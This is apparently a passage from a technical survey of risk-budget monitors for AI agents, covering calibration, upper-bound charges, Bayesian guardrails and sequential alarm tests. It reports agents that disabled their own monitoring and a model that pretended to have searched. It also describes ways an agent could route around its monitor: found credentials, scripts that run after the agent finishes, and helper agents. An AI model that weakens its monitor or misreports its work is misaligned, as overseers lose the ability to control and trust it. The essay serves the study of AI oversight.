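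Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, found a case where adaptive choices can use more of the privacy budget than fixed ones. The most exact accounting describes each query's privacy loss by a probability distribution, and some pairs of distributions have no clear order. Suppose an analyst makes one query and then chooses between two others. Either choice may fit the budget on its own, but choosing between them based on the first answer can exceed it, so checking each branch separately isn't enough, as in the coin-flip example.

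Their solution is to update the remaining budget so that it and the query's charge together never exceed the old budget. Subtracting a charge from a risk budget does this. With single numbers, the larger of two charges is always one of the two, so if each fits within the budget, choosing between them after seeing a result can't push the total over it. A monitor that adds up valid charges therefore needs no extra budget to let the agent adapt. Even in the harder case, Regehr and colleagues proved that for a common type of query and budget, the privacy guarantee weakens by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of queries.

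### Every transition has to pass through the monitor

A privacy filter works because the analyst can reach the data only through it. A risk budget likewise requires every transition to pass through an intact monitor. The database agent might find other routes, such as a password in a configuration file, a script that runs after the agent has finished, or another agent that follows its instructions. The monitor would not count the risk on those routes, so its budget would no longer bound the total failure probability.

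An agent can weaken its monitor without being hostile. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI's agents weakened theirs in two cases after treating routine coding instructions as permission.

In principle, the budget can handle actions that limit later monitoring. Before allowing a call that would switch it off, the monitor needs enough budget left to cover the risk of any failure that could follow, which may be close to 100% for an unsupervised agent. The monitor should therefore refuse the call. Similarly, if the monitor won't be able to check a scheduled script's actions one by one, it has to deduct the script's risk from the budget when the agent schedules it.

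But the monitor can block such a call or count it against the budget only if it detects what the call does. So the company also has to keep the monitor's settings, its budget record and any unmonitored credentials where the agent can't reach them.

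## What happens to the bound when the risk estimates are wrong?

The guarantees for the database agent assume that every charge is at least as large as the conditional risk of its call. The monitor can't check this because it observes only whether a call failed, not how likely it was to fail. Overestimating the risk restricts the agent more than necessary but keeps the bound valid, while underestimating it can push the total failure probability well above the limit.

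### How errors add up

The total failure probability equals the expected sum of the conditional risks over the steps that the run reaches, so any shortfall in the charges adds to it directly. If the true risk is at most $k$ times the charge at every step, then

$$P(\text{any failure}) \le E\Big[\sum_t k\,c_t\Big] \le k\alpha.$$

If the true risk instead exceeds the charge by at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, then

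$$P(\text{any failure}) \le E\Big[\sum_t (c_t + \varepsilon)\Big] \le \alpha + T\varepsilon.$$

If the limit is 1% and the true risks are twice the estimates counted against it, the total risk can reach 2%. Underestimating each call's risk by only 0.001 percentage points can also raise the total to 2% over 1,000 calls, because the errors add up to 1 percentage point.

The kind of error determines which calls affect the total most. In the run with 992 reads at one in a million and eight emails at 0.1%, doubling the risk of every email adds 0.8 percentage points to the total, while doubling the risk of every read adds only 0.1. But adding 0.001 percentage points to the risk of every call adds 0.99 points through the reads and less than 0.01 through the emails. Errors this small are hard to rule out by testing, because the company would need about 300,000 reads without a failure to show with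 95% confidence that a read's risk is below 0.001%.

The bound can still hold when some charges are too low, provided others are high enough to compensate, because the proof only requires the charges to cover the risks on average over the steps the run reaches. But the agent's choices determine which steps those are, so errors that cancelled out in a test on past data may not cancel out in a run with a different mix of steps.

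### Setting aside a margin

If the company knows how large the error can be, it can add that amount to each charge. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use a margin of this kind in a system that continually estimates the risks from an AI system's data, hardware and model. Each of these three components has a risk limit, and the designer accepts a small probability $\delta$ that any component exceeds its limit during the next $T$ steps. The system divides $\delta$ into shares, one for each component at each step. It must keep the estimated probability of exceeding a limit below

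$$\text{share} - \varepsilon_{\text{cal}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$ is the largest amount by which an estimate can be too low. The true probability is then at most the share, and the shares add up to at most $\delta$.

If the shares are equal, each is $\delta/(3T)$, and the calibration error can't be larger than that. For $\delta = 1\%$ and $T = 1{,}000$ steps, the limit is one in 300,000.

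The theorem in CENTRY limits the probability that a level of risk passes a threshold, not the probability of a failure. The same subtraction also works for failures, with the same drawback. If the database monitor added 0.001% to every charge, the margins alone would use up the whole 1%. A margin is practical for rare, risky calls. Adding 0.01% to each of the eight emails uses 0.08%, which just fits into the 0.1% that the run would otherwise leave unused. For the reads, the company needs a much smaller margin or a technical safeguard, such as read-only credentials.

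Banerjee and Raju assume that the margin covers the error given any history, and they warn that the operator must establish this for each deployment. Ordinary test data usually support only a weaker claim.

### Right on average, wrong for this customer

A risk estimator is *calibrated on average* if a fraction $q$ of all the calls it assigns a risk of $q$ fail. It is *conditionally calibrated* if, for every history, its estimate equals the true risk given that history.

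Suppose the agent works for many companies. Half have up-to-date address lists, and their emails carry no risk, while the other half have outdated lists, and each of their emails carries a 0.2% risk. The monitor can't tell the lists apart and estimates 0.1% for every email. If we tested this estimate across all companies, it would match the average risk exactly.

At a company with an outdated list, however, the true risk of each email is twice the amount charged to the budget. Ten emails use up the 1% budget, and the true total is about 2%. This happens because the agent works where the risk is high, not because anyone selected the underestimated calls, as in the earlier example of an agent that proposed only tables without a backup.

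The 1% bound still holds on average across all companies because half of the runs carry no risk, but a company with an outdated list can exceed it. The bound also fails on average if agents in use encounter outdated lists more often than they did in the test. The error can be much larger than a factor of two. If only one list in 20 is outdated and these lists carry all the risk, their true risk is 20 times the average.

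Real differences between tasks can be this large. In the agent runs that *SafetyDrift* (2026) analyses, all 100 research and communication tasks ended in a safety violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling tasks, but only 2 of 67 code-debugging tasks did. The pooled rate across the three groups is 68%. If every task were charged at that rate, the charge would be over 20 times too high for debugging and about a third too low for research and communication.

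Separate estimates for each kind of task reduce the problem, but risks can still vary within a group. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, cite a mathematical limit on such refinement. Without assumptions about the data, no method can use a finite sample to guarantee the right coverage for every individual input unless it gives trivial answers. For a risk monitor, that would mean estimating every risk at 100%. A long, detailed history may occur only once, so past runs are informative about it only if we assume that similar histories carry similar risks.

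In one test of ReCIRC, a model had to outline polyps in colonoscopy images while missing an average of at most 10% of the polyp pixels. With a single threshold for all images, the share of missed pixels rose sharply on difficult ones. ReCIRC instead estimates how the risk varies between images and adjusts the threshold for each. This kept the share near 10% at all levels of difficulty. The average guarantee holds even if the risk estimates are poor, but the improvement on difficult images depends on their accuracy.

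Risk estimates can also match the observed rate on average simply because of how the model is built. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns when an AI agent's run is heading for failure, includes a learned model that estimates the probability of breaking one rule at 0.152. The rate in its calibration data is also 0.152, but the way the model is built guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate for new runs.

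### When a calibrated system changes

Average calibration can also break the supermartingale behind an anytime-valid test. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, study a service that answers questions using retrieved documents. For each question, it returns a set of possible answers, and it records a miss if the set omits the correct one. A monitor should raise an alarm when the miss rate exceeds an allowance $b$. It multiplies its wealth after each question by

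$$1 + \lambda(M - b),$$

where $M$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If the true miss rate is at most $b$, the wealth doesn't grow on average and false alarms are rare.

Suppose the service uses 100 labelled questions to set the cutoff for including an answer, aiming for a 10% miss rate. The standard method, conformal prediction, keeps the miss rate at or below 10% on average over all possible samples of 100 questions, but the service has only one sample. Using Dubey and Huo's distribution, we calculate that about 45% of samples leave the true miss rate above 10%. With any of those samples, a monitor with a 10% allowance would have favourable bets at every question. Its wealth would tend to grow until it raised an alarm, even though the service had not changed.

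Dubey and Huo replace the average with an upper bound that has a known probability of being wrong. If that probability is 1.25%, the allowance in this example rises from 10% to 17.5%. Every calibration attempt, including those the operator later discards, uses a share of a fixed total error probability. If the number of attempts has no limit, the shares shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within that total. Each attempt uses its share only once, so one certificate can cover any number of questions, as long as the distribution of the scores doesn't change.

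In a simulation with 100 changes to the system, certifying each version at an error level of 5% led to a false alarm or a wrong certificate in 99.18% of runs. Splitting the 5% among the versions reduced this to 4.90%. In another test, where a smaller language model replaced the original, recalibrating on fresh data kept the miss rate at 8.9%, below the 10% target, but reusing the old model's calibration let it rise to 15.4%. A company that updates its database agent should likewise expect to recalibrate its risk estimates.

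### Charging an upper bound

Dubey and Huo's guarantee limits false alarms, but a similar proof bounds the probability of failure. Suppose the monitor deducts an estimated upper bound on each call's risk from its budget, and that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every deduction in the run is at least as large as the call's conditional risk. If the deductions never total more than $\alpha$, the total failure probability is at most $\alpha + \delta$.

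One might try to prove this by looking only at the runs in which all the bounds hold and arguing that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them fail. That isn't necessarily true. Suppose the first step has a 1% risk and a 1% charge, and after a safe first step the next charge is too low half the time. All the bounds hold in the 1% of runs that fail at once and in 49.5% that continue. Among these runs, failures at the first step make up

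$$0.01/0.505 \approx 2\%.$$

Selecting runs by what happens later has changed the risk of the first step.

The proof avoids this by freezing the account. Let $\sigma$ be the first step at which the charge is lower than the conditional risk. Both numbers are fixed before the outcome of the step, so whether the run has reached $\sigma$ doesn't depend on that outcome. Now consider only what happens before $\sigma$. Every charge in that part of the run covers its risk, and the charges add up to at most $\alpha$, so the probability of a failure before $\sigma$ is at most $\alpha$. A failure at $\sigma$ or later can occur only in a run where a bound was wrong, and such runs have a probability of at most $\delta$. Therefore

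$$P(\text{any failure}) \le P(\text{failure before } \sigma) + P(\sigma \text{ occurs}) \le \alpha + \delta.$$

The monitor doesn't need to detect whether or when $\sigma$ occurs. The proof assumes nothing about what happens after $\sigma$, so it covers the case where failure is certain once a bound is wrong. Dubey and Huo do much the same by setting the wealth to zero as soon as a certificate in use is wrong, though only in the proof.

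For the database agent, the company could reserve 0.2% for wrong bounds and let the monitor spend the other 0.8%. How much data would that take? Suppose all customer emails carry the same unknown risk and the company has sent $n$ of them without a failure. The upper bound is then about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The company needs about 6,200 emails without a failure to get the upper bound on the failure rate down to 0.1% with $\delta$ at 0.2%. Making $\delta$ ten times smaller takes only 37% more data, so it makes sense to reserve little of the total risk budget for wrong bounds.

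But if an email's true risk is 0.1%, we should expect about six failures in 6,200. The upper bound on the risk would then be nearly 0.3%, so the monitor could permit only two emails instead of eight. The agent would lose most of its emails because the risk estimate is uncertain, even though the risk is no higher than before.

The monitor can use one bound for a whole run, because a correct bound on a fixed risk stays correct. If the company estimates separate risks for emails, deletions and reads, it has to divide $\delta$ among them. If the monitor revises a bound as results come in, it needs a confidence sequence so that the bound holds at every revision.

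If the company uses the same data for 50 missions, it counts $\delta$ only once, so the probability that at least one mission fails is at most $50 \times 0.8\% + 0.2\% = 40.2\%$. However, if the data are misleading, the monitor subtracts too little from the risk budget in all 50 missions.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Counting past failures works when there are many similar calls to count. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a way to bound the risk of an action that may have no close precedent. They start with a set of theories about the world, each of which assigns probabilities to future observations and to harm from a proposed action. As observations come in, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the theories that predicted them well. A theory's weight is called its *prior* before any data and its *posterior* afterward.

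Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its predictions, the majority can outvote that member. The highest prediction on the committee is always a safe upper bound, but if the method used it, a single absurd theory could block every action. The method therefore has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one.

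#### Why the true theory keeps its weight

Let $w_t$ be the posterior weight of the true theory after $t$ observations. Its inverse, $1/w_t$, is a supermartingale. To see why, let $p(z)$ be the true probability of the next observation $z$ and $m(z)$ the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1}{w_t} = \frac{1}{w_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{m(z)}{p(z)}.$$

When we average over the possible observations, the true probabilities cancel:

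$$\sum_z p(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{p(z)} = \sum_z m(z) \le 1.$$

The sums run over the observations that can really occur.

For example, suppose the true theory gives an event a 10% chance, a rival gives it 50%, and both start with a weight of one half. The inverse weight of the true theory is 2. If the event happens, the true theory's weight falls to 1/6 and the inverse rises to 6. If it doesn't, the weight rises to 9/14 and the inverse falls to about 1.56. The average is

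$$0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 1.56 \approx 2.$$

If the true theory has prior weight $w_0$, Ville's inequality says that the probability of its weight ever falling to $\delta w_0$ or below is at most $\delta$. For example, if the true theory starts at 10%, there is at most a 1% chance that its weight ever drops to 0.1%. This holds no matter how each observation depends on the earlier ones, so the agent can react to what it sees.

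#### Searching for the worst credible prediction

The method ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\beta$ is below $\delta w_0$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at every step. The highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true harm probability.

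Suppose four theories assess a deletion that the database agent has proposed:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability that the deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.01% |
| B | 25% | 0.02% |
| C | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| D | 0.1% | 50% |

With $\beta$ at 1%, the set contains theories A, B and C, so the bound is 0.3%. The weighted average over all four theories is 0.077%, about a quarter of the true risk if C is right. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05% adds D to the set, which raises the bound to 50%, and the monitor blocks the deletion.

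Bengio and colleagues also derive a simpler bound, which divides the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability by $\delta w_0$. With $\delta$ at 1% and the prior $w_0$ at 10%, this multiplies the product by 1,000, so the bound can easily exceed 100%. They prove a stronger result for observations drawn independently from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the largest product predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so a monitor couldn't determine when to start relying on it.

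#### What the prior has to contain

All these results require the true theory to have a prior weight above zero, and the smaller that weight is, the smaller $\beta$ must be. If a million theories start with equal weight and $\delta$ is 0.2%, then $\beta$ must be below two in a billion. Almost any theory that the data haven't firmly ruled out would then remain in the set, and the one that predicts the highest risk would determine the charge.

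If the true theory is missing from the set, the guarantee no longer applies. With independent data, the posterior would concentrate on the theories closest to the truth overall. Such a theory could be accurate on thousands of ordinary queries and still be badly wrong about the rare query that destroys data. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future bounds might use partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

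The cautious search also helps when records of harm are unreliable. Two theories might differ only in what they define as harm. Under one, harm is the actual loss of data, and under the other, it is a loss that appears in the log. As long as the log is accurate, no observation can distinguish the theories, so their relative weights don't change. With a small enough $\beta$, both are likely to stay in the set. If the first theory also defines tampering with the log as harm, the monitor can block the first attempt.

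#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small game with ten possible actions. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each action, so there are 1,024 theories, all with the same prior. The agent learns from the rewards it receives. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but it ends early in an explosion if a reward exceeds a set level. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion is above a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared several ways of estimating that probability.

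When $\beta$ was close to zero, there were few explosions, but the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. Explosions were frequent when $\beta$ was close to one, because the guardrail rarely intervened. Values in between gave results similar to averaging the theories, and sometimes worse on both safety and reward. The theorem gives an informative guarantee here only if $\beta$ is below 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, so only very cautious settings had one.

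With a large $\beta$, the guardrail overestimated the risk of most actions but usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Checking how often the bound held across all actions would not have revealed this.

Explosions were frequent even with a guardrail that knew the true probabilities, when it permitted actions with up to a 10% risk. Bengio and colleagues calculate that taking 25 actions, each with a risk of exactly 10%, would cause an explosion in about 93% of episodes. Their bound applies to one action at a time, so it doesn't limit the total risk of an episode on its own.

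The bound on each action's risk can be deducted from a risk budget of $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds at every step and for every action the agent might propose, so the total failure probability is at most $\alpha + \delta$. Because it covers every possible action, the bound remains valid even when the agent picks the action with the lowest bound.

A practical monitor would need a neural network to approximate the posteriors and search for the cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for that network's errors and how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit them.

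### Shields that learn their model

A shield can also estimate its model from the agent's own experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests several ways to do this when the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. One method uses a single estimate for each probability. Another uses intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true values. A third updates its intervals faster but gives no guarantee with finite data.

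The default shield uses the worst-case probabilities within the faster intervals. It is meant to keep the chance of a violation over the next 100 steps below 5%. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another one, the trained agent still had an 8.3% chance of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 training runs. The researchers computed this figure from the true probabilities, so it isn't a result of testing too few episodes. Updating the shield more often raised the rate, from 7.0% with an update every 2,000 episodes to 12.9% with one every 250.

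They trace the problem to the data that the shield lets the agent collect. Early in training, the agent finds a mediocre route. As it repeats that route, the intervals there narrow, so the route appears safer than others it has rarely tried. The shield then keeps the agent on it, even if a safer route exists. Pessimistic estimates therefore don't always produce safer behaviour. But wrong estimates may not explain the whole excess over 5%. In this task, the shield often found no action that met the threshold. When that happens, it permits any action whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best.

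The intervals with a guarantee need more data, and they sometimes remained too wide for the shield to find any action that met the threshold. As with the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, more data can narrow the intervals but can't prove that a failure is impossible.

A forecast can also cover too short a period. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of failure, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. When the shield's forecast covered 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, compared with none when it covered 100 steps.

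### How accurate are predictions of AI failures?

A monitor for a language-model agent could ask the model how risky a call is, or use a separate classifier. Most tests of such predictors report the *expected calibration error*, where zero means perfect calibration. This measure groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency.

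Agents can greatly underestimate their own risk of failure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model reviewed its finished work and predicted success in 77% of cases, but it had succeeded in only 22%.

Training can reduce such errors. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent on simulated household tasks to predict at each step whether it would eventually succeed, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and found it harder to predict which attempts at the same task would fail.

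Separate safety classifiers have a similar weakness. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), some of the classifiers that were best at separating safe from unsafe text gave less reliable probabilities than weaker ones. The lowest average calibration error in its comparison was 0.0875. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a security filter has made the right decision. On new datasets, the models were good at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be correct, but the lowest calibration error was 0.206. A good ranking can help a monitor decide which calls a person should review, but it doesn't provide a probability to count against the risk budget.

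These errors of 9 to 21 percentage points are far larger than the 1% budget for a whole run. Even a low calibration error wouldn't guarantee the bound, because rare failures barely affect that measure. If one email in 1,000 causes a failure, a predictor that assigns every email a risk of zero has a calibration error of only 0.001. The monitor would then deduct nothing from the budget for each email, so the agent could send an unlimited number of them.

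#### Measuring rare failures

Two recent studies measure how far off estimates of rare failures tend to be. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next response in real conversations with earlier OpenAI models. They then compared the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates after release. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

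The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors seemed to come from differences between the test environment and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues caution that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

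*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) avoids the need for such large samples by making failures more common. The method compares a model before and after extra training that reduces insecure code. It reverses the change in the model's word-by-word probabilities, and goes further in that direction, to create a version that fails often enough to measure. It then extrapolates back to the original failure rate. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, this works for rates as low as one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

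One of the other estimates was 0.12 times the counted rate, so a monitor that used it as a charge would undercharge by a factor of eight. A second method, which reweights the same outputs, did much worse on some tasks. On one, its estimate was 0.013 times the counted rate, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.02, so even the top of the interval was 50 times too low. The failing programs that the unmodified model wrote in this task never appeared among the sampled failures, and the interval doesn't cover kinds of failure that are missing from the sample. An upper bound calculated from such an interval would not support the $\alpha + \delta$ guarantee.

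Both studies estimate a rate for a fixed prompt or for a whole category of traffic, but a monitor needs the risk of a particular call. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, come closer by estimating the probability of a bad response separately for each query. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast problems for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A company can learn from such a forecast that some future call will be much riskier than any in its tests, but not which one.

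If the company has to allow for a factor of five, the monitor must charge 0.5% for each email and five in a million for each read. The 992 reads then use about half of the 1% budget, which leaves room for one email instead of eight. With a factor of 21, the reads alone would exceed the budget.

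## Can the monitor notice in time that its estimates are wrong?

If the database monitor's estimates are too low, bad outcomes should occur more often than it reported. A statistical test can look for that excess during the run, but it only helps if it raises an alarm before the damage occurs.

### A bet against the reported risk

The hypothesis under test is that every charge covers the conditional risk, $r_t \le c_t$. As in the earlier test of draft replies, a bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each step multiplies it by

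$$1 + \lambda_t(F_t - c_t),$$

where $F_t$ is 1 if the step fails and 0 if it is safe. The bettor chooses $\lambda_t$, between 0 and $1/c_t$, before the outcome. The expected multiplier is $1 + \lambda_t(r_t - c_t)$, which is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) applies the same principle to weather forecasts.

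If each invoice email has a charge of 0.1% and the stake is $\lambda = 1$, a safe email multiplies the wealth by 0.999 and a failure multiplies it by 1.999. About 690 safe emails then cancel the evidence from one failure. With $\lambda = 500$, a safe email halves the wealth and a failure multiplies it by about 500.

A safe step never increases the bettor's wealth, whatever the stake, so the wealth is at most 1 until the first failure, and the alarm requires 20. Any other test that uses only failures as evidence has the same limitation, because the hypothesis includes the case where the calls carry no risk at all. In that case every step is safe, so a test that raised an alarm after enough safe steps would always raise a false one.

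A single failure can be enough to raise the alarm. If the charges are right, a run with a 1% budget fails at most 1% of the time, so a failure is strong evidence that they are wrong. A bettor who always stakes $\lambda = 1/B$ against the charges, where $B$ is the remaining budget, has at least 100 times the starting wealth when a failure occurs. The alarm can protect the company's other missions, but it comes too late to save this customer's data.

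### Near misses

To get a warning before the first failure, the monitor needs events that are related to failures but happen more often or do less harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations that deploy AI systems routinely record near misses and use them to update their controls, as high-reliability industries do.

Suppose a program checks the recipients of each invoice email before it goes out. It catches a wrong address in 2% of emails and misses one for every 20 it catches, so the risk of a failure is 0.1% per email. The caught addresses are near misses, and the bettor can now bet on them, with 2% as the reported rate.

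A result about near misses says something about failures only if there is a known link between the two. If $m_t$ is the probability of a near miss, the monitor needs a number $\rho$ such that

$$r_t \le \rho\, m_t.$$

Here $\rho$ is 1/20. The test checks $m_t$ but not $\rho$. If the address checker starts letting more wrong addresses through, it records fewer near misses while the risk rises, so the test has less evidence for raising an alarm. The test also can't detect a failure that has no near misses, such as the deletion of a table that everyone wrongly believed had a backup.

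The link between mistakes and failures can vary greatly between kinds of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs. Agents recovered from their first mistake in 76% of cases in software engineering, but in only 16% to 18% when operating a computer. The same number of mistakes would therefore lead to far more failures in computer operation. Agents that were aware of their mistake recovered at nearly the same rate as those that weren't, with a difference of no more than two percentage points.

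Another proxy is a score from a separate model that judges the run so far. Sadhuka and colleagues' E-valuator test (2025), as summarised by Schirmer and colleagues, compares how likely the observed scores are in unsuccessful and in successful runs. It learns both distributions from past runs, which is difficult when the failure has never happened. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists which signals best predict an agent's failures as an open question.

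### How long the alarm takes

Suppose near misses really occur at twice the reported rate $p$, and the bettor stakes $\lambda = 1$. Each near miss then doubles the wealth, and each step without one reduces it by a fraction of about $p$. Over $n$ steps we expect $2pn$ near misses, so the logarithm of the wealth grows to about

$$2pn\ln 2 - pn \approx 0.386\,pn.$$

The alarm needs $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about $7.8/p$ steps. By then there have been about 16 near misses.

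No other test can do much better. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove a lower bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*. Any test that limits the probability of a false alarm to $\delta$ and is certain to detect the violation eventually needs, on average, at least $\ln(1/\delta)$ observations divided by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average evidence that one observation can provide. For a rare event at $k$ times its reported rate, the divergence is about $p(k\ln k - k + 1)$. With $k = 2$, the bound is the same $7.8/p$.

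The table shows what the bound gives for a 5% false-alarm limit. The last two columns use the email example, with one failure for every 20 near misses.

| True rate, relative to reported | Near misses before the alarm | Steps before the alarm | Budget charged meanwhile | Failures expected meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42 | 28/p | 139% | 2.1 |
| 2 times | 16 | 7.8/p | 39% | 0.8 |
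| 5 times | 4 | 0.74/p | 3.7% | 0.2 |
| 10 times | 2 | 0.21/p | 1.1% | 0.1 |

A 1% budget covers ten emails. If the true risk is double the charge, the test needs about 390 emails to raise an alarm, so the budget runs out long before then. Even if the true risk is ten times the charge, the alarm comes, on average, slightly after the budget runs out.

The test can still help over many missions if it keeps its wealth from one to the next. At ten emails per mission, 390 emails take 39 missions. With a true risk of 0.2% per email, the probability of at least one failure by then is

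$$1 - 0.998^{390} \approx 54\%.$$

Betting on the failures themselves would take about 7,800 emails and 16 failures.

More frequent near misses don't help if failures become more frequent in proportion. The budget charged during the delay is $\rho p \times 7.8/p = 7.8\rho$, which doesn't depend on $p$. For the average alarm to come within a 1% budget when the true risk is double the estimate, there must be about 780 near misses for every failure. The company therefore needs a very common warning sign that rarely leads to harm, and it must know how often that sign does lead to harm.

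#### When the risk changes later

These delays apply only if the estimates were wrong from the start. If the risk rises later, a bettor who has been staking all along will have lost most of the wealth by then. After 1,000 emails at the reported 2% rate and a stake of 1, the wealth is typically about 0.002. If the rate then doubles, it takes about 800 more emails just to get back to 1.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for data that may change at any time and in any way. After each decision, the system learns the correct answer and records a loss $z_t$ between 0 and 1. The bet has the same form as the one on failures, with $z_t$ as the outcome and the permitted expected loss $\varepsilon$ in place of the charge. The bettor stakes nothing while the average loss so far is at or below $\varepsilon$, which avoids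 most betting losses in a safe period. But a long safe period also keeps that average low after the risk has risen, which delays detection. The paper's rough estimate of the worst-case delay therefore grows with the time before the change, and it shrinks with larger violations.

If the expected loss never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the probability of ever getting an alarm is at most $\delta$. If it exceeds $\varepsilon$ at all but finitely many steps, an alarm is certain to come eventually, but the theorem doesn't bound how long that takes. Timans and colleagues run one test for each possible setting of the system, such as the threshold for flagging an unusual image. The false-alarm limit holds for each setting separately, but doesn't cover a user who keeps switching to whichever setting currently looks best.

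Timans and colleagues ran one experiment on a stream of images in which the share of unfamiliar ones rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. They also used satellite images from several years and records of a ship's turbine as it wore out. An alarm based on the plain average loss went off quickly but was often false. The betting test stayed within its 10% limit and had the shortest delays of the methods with such a guarantee.

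*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) adapts this kind of test to agents that use tools and checks for an alarm after each tool call. However, the correct answer may arrive late or be expensive to obtain. For example, a company may not discover for weeks that an agent deleted the wrong record. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a few human labels with labels from another model. In its test on a question-answering model, the true risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone.

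### Checking ordinary predictions

A monitor with a model of its environment can learn from every step, because the model predicts safe transitions as well as unsafe ones. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) score each prediction against the state that follows. At each step, their monitor reports a range for the model's average expected score so far, and with high probability all of these ranges contain the true value. Each step takes about 260 microseconds, even with a million possible next states. A version that compares two models can often identify the better one after a few hundred observations.

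The average score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model estimates an email's risk of failure at 0.1% when the true risk is 0.2%. On the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities and runs from 0 to 2, this error adds an average of two millionths. A model can therefore score well on thousands of database queries and still estimate the risk of a deletion at half its true value. Henzinger and colleagues offer a weighted version that gives more weight to important transitions, such as an exit from a region that the model treats as permanently safe. They also note that, without assumptions about the environment, a good record gives little information about future predictions.

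*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) looks for changes in a model's errors. For each new case, it calculates the share of reference cases with a larger error, breaking ties at random. As long as nothing changes, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the errors grow, low shares become more common, and a bettor can profit by betting on them.

Some changes are harmless. For example, a hospital may start to see younger patients, for whom its model is more accurate. WATCH therefore runs another test on the inputs alone. When that test detects a change, WATCH reweights the reference cases to resemble the new inputs and raises the main alarm only if the errors still don't fit the reweighted cases. An alarm without a change in the inputs suggests that the relation between inputs and answers has changed.

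Prinster and colleagues tested detection speed with a false-alarm limit of 1%. On data about medical expenses, bicycle rentals and superconductors, their method detected a harmful change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations. An earlier method that bets directly on the error rate took 537, 603 and 803. They also tried a procedure that accumulates evidence from every possible starting point, so a long safe period before the change delays detection less. It cut the delays to 102, 156 and 143, but it has a weaker guarantee, which is that the average time to a false alarm is at least a chosen length, here 20,000 observations.

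The theory needs to assume that each new observation may depend on which values have already occurred, but not on their order. Earlier versions of the paper left out this assumption, and Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem after finding a counterexample with three observations. The assumption holds in their main application, where observations are independent, but not for a database agent that chooses its next call in response to the latest result.

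WATCH also tests for change rather than for a level of risk. If the risk estimates were already half the true values in the reference data and stay that way, there is no change to trigger an alarm.

### Watching a safety certificate

A barrier certificate is more closely linked to failure, because its starting value bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state as long as its value doesn't rise on average. A monitor can test that condition at every step, without waiting for a failure.

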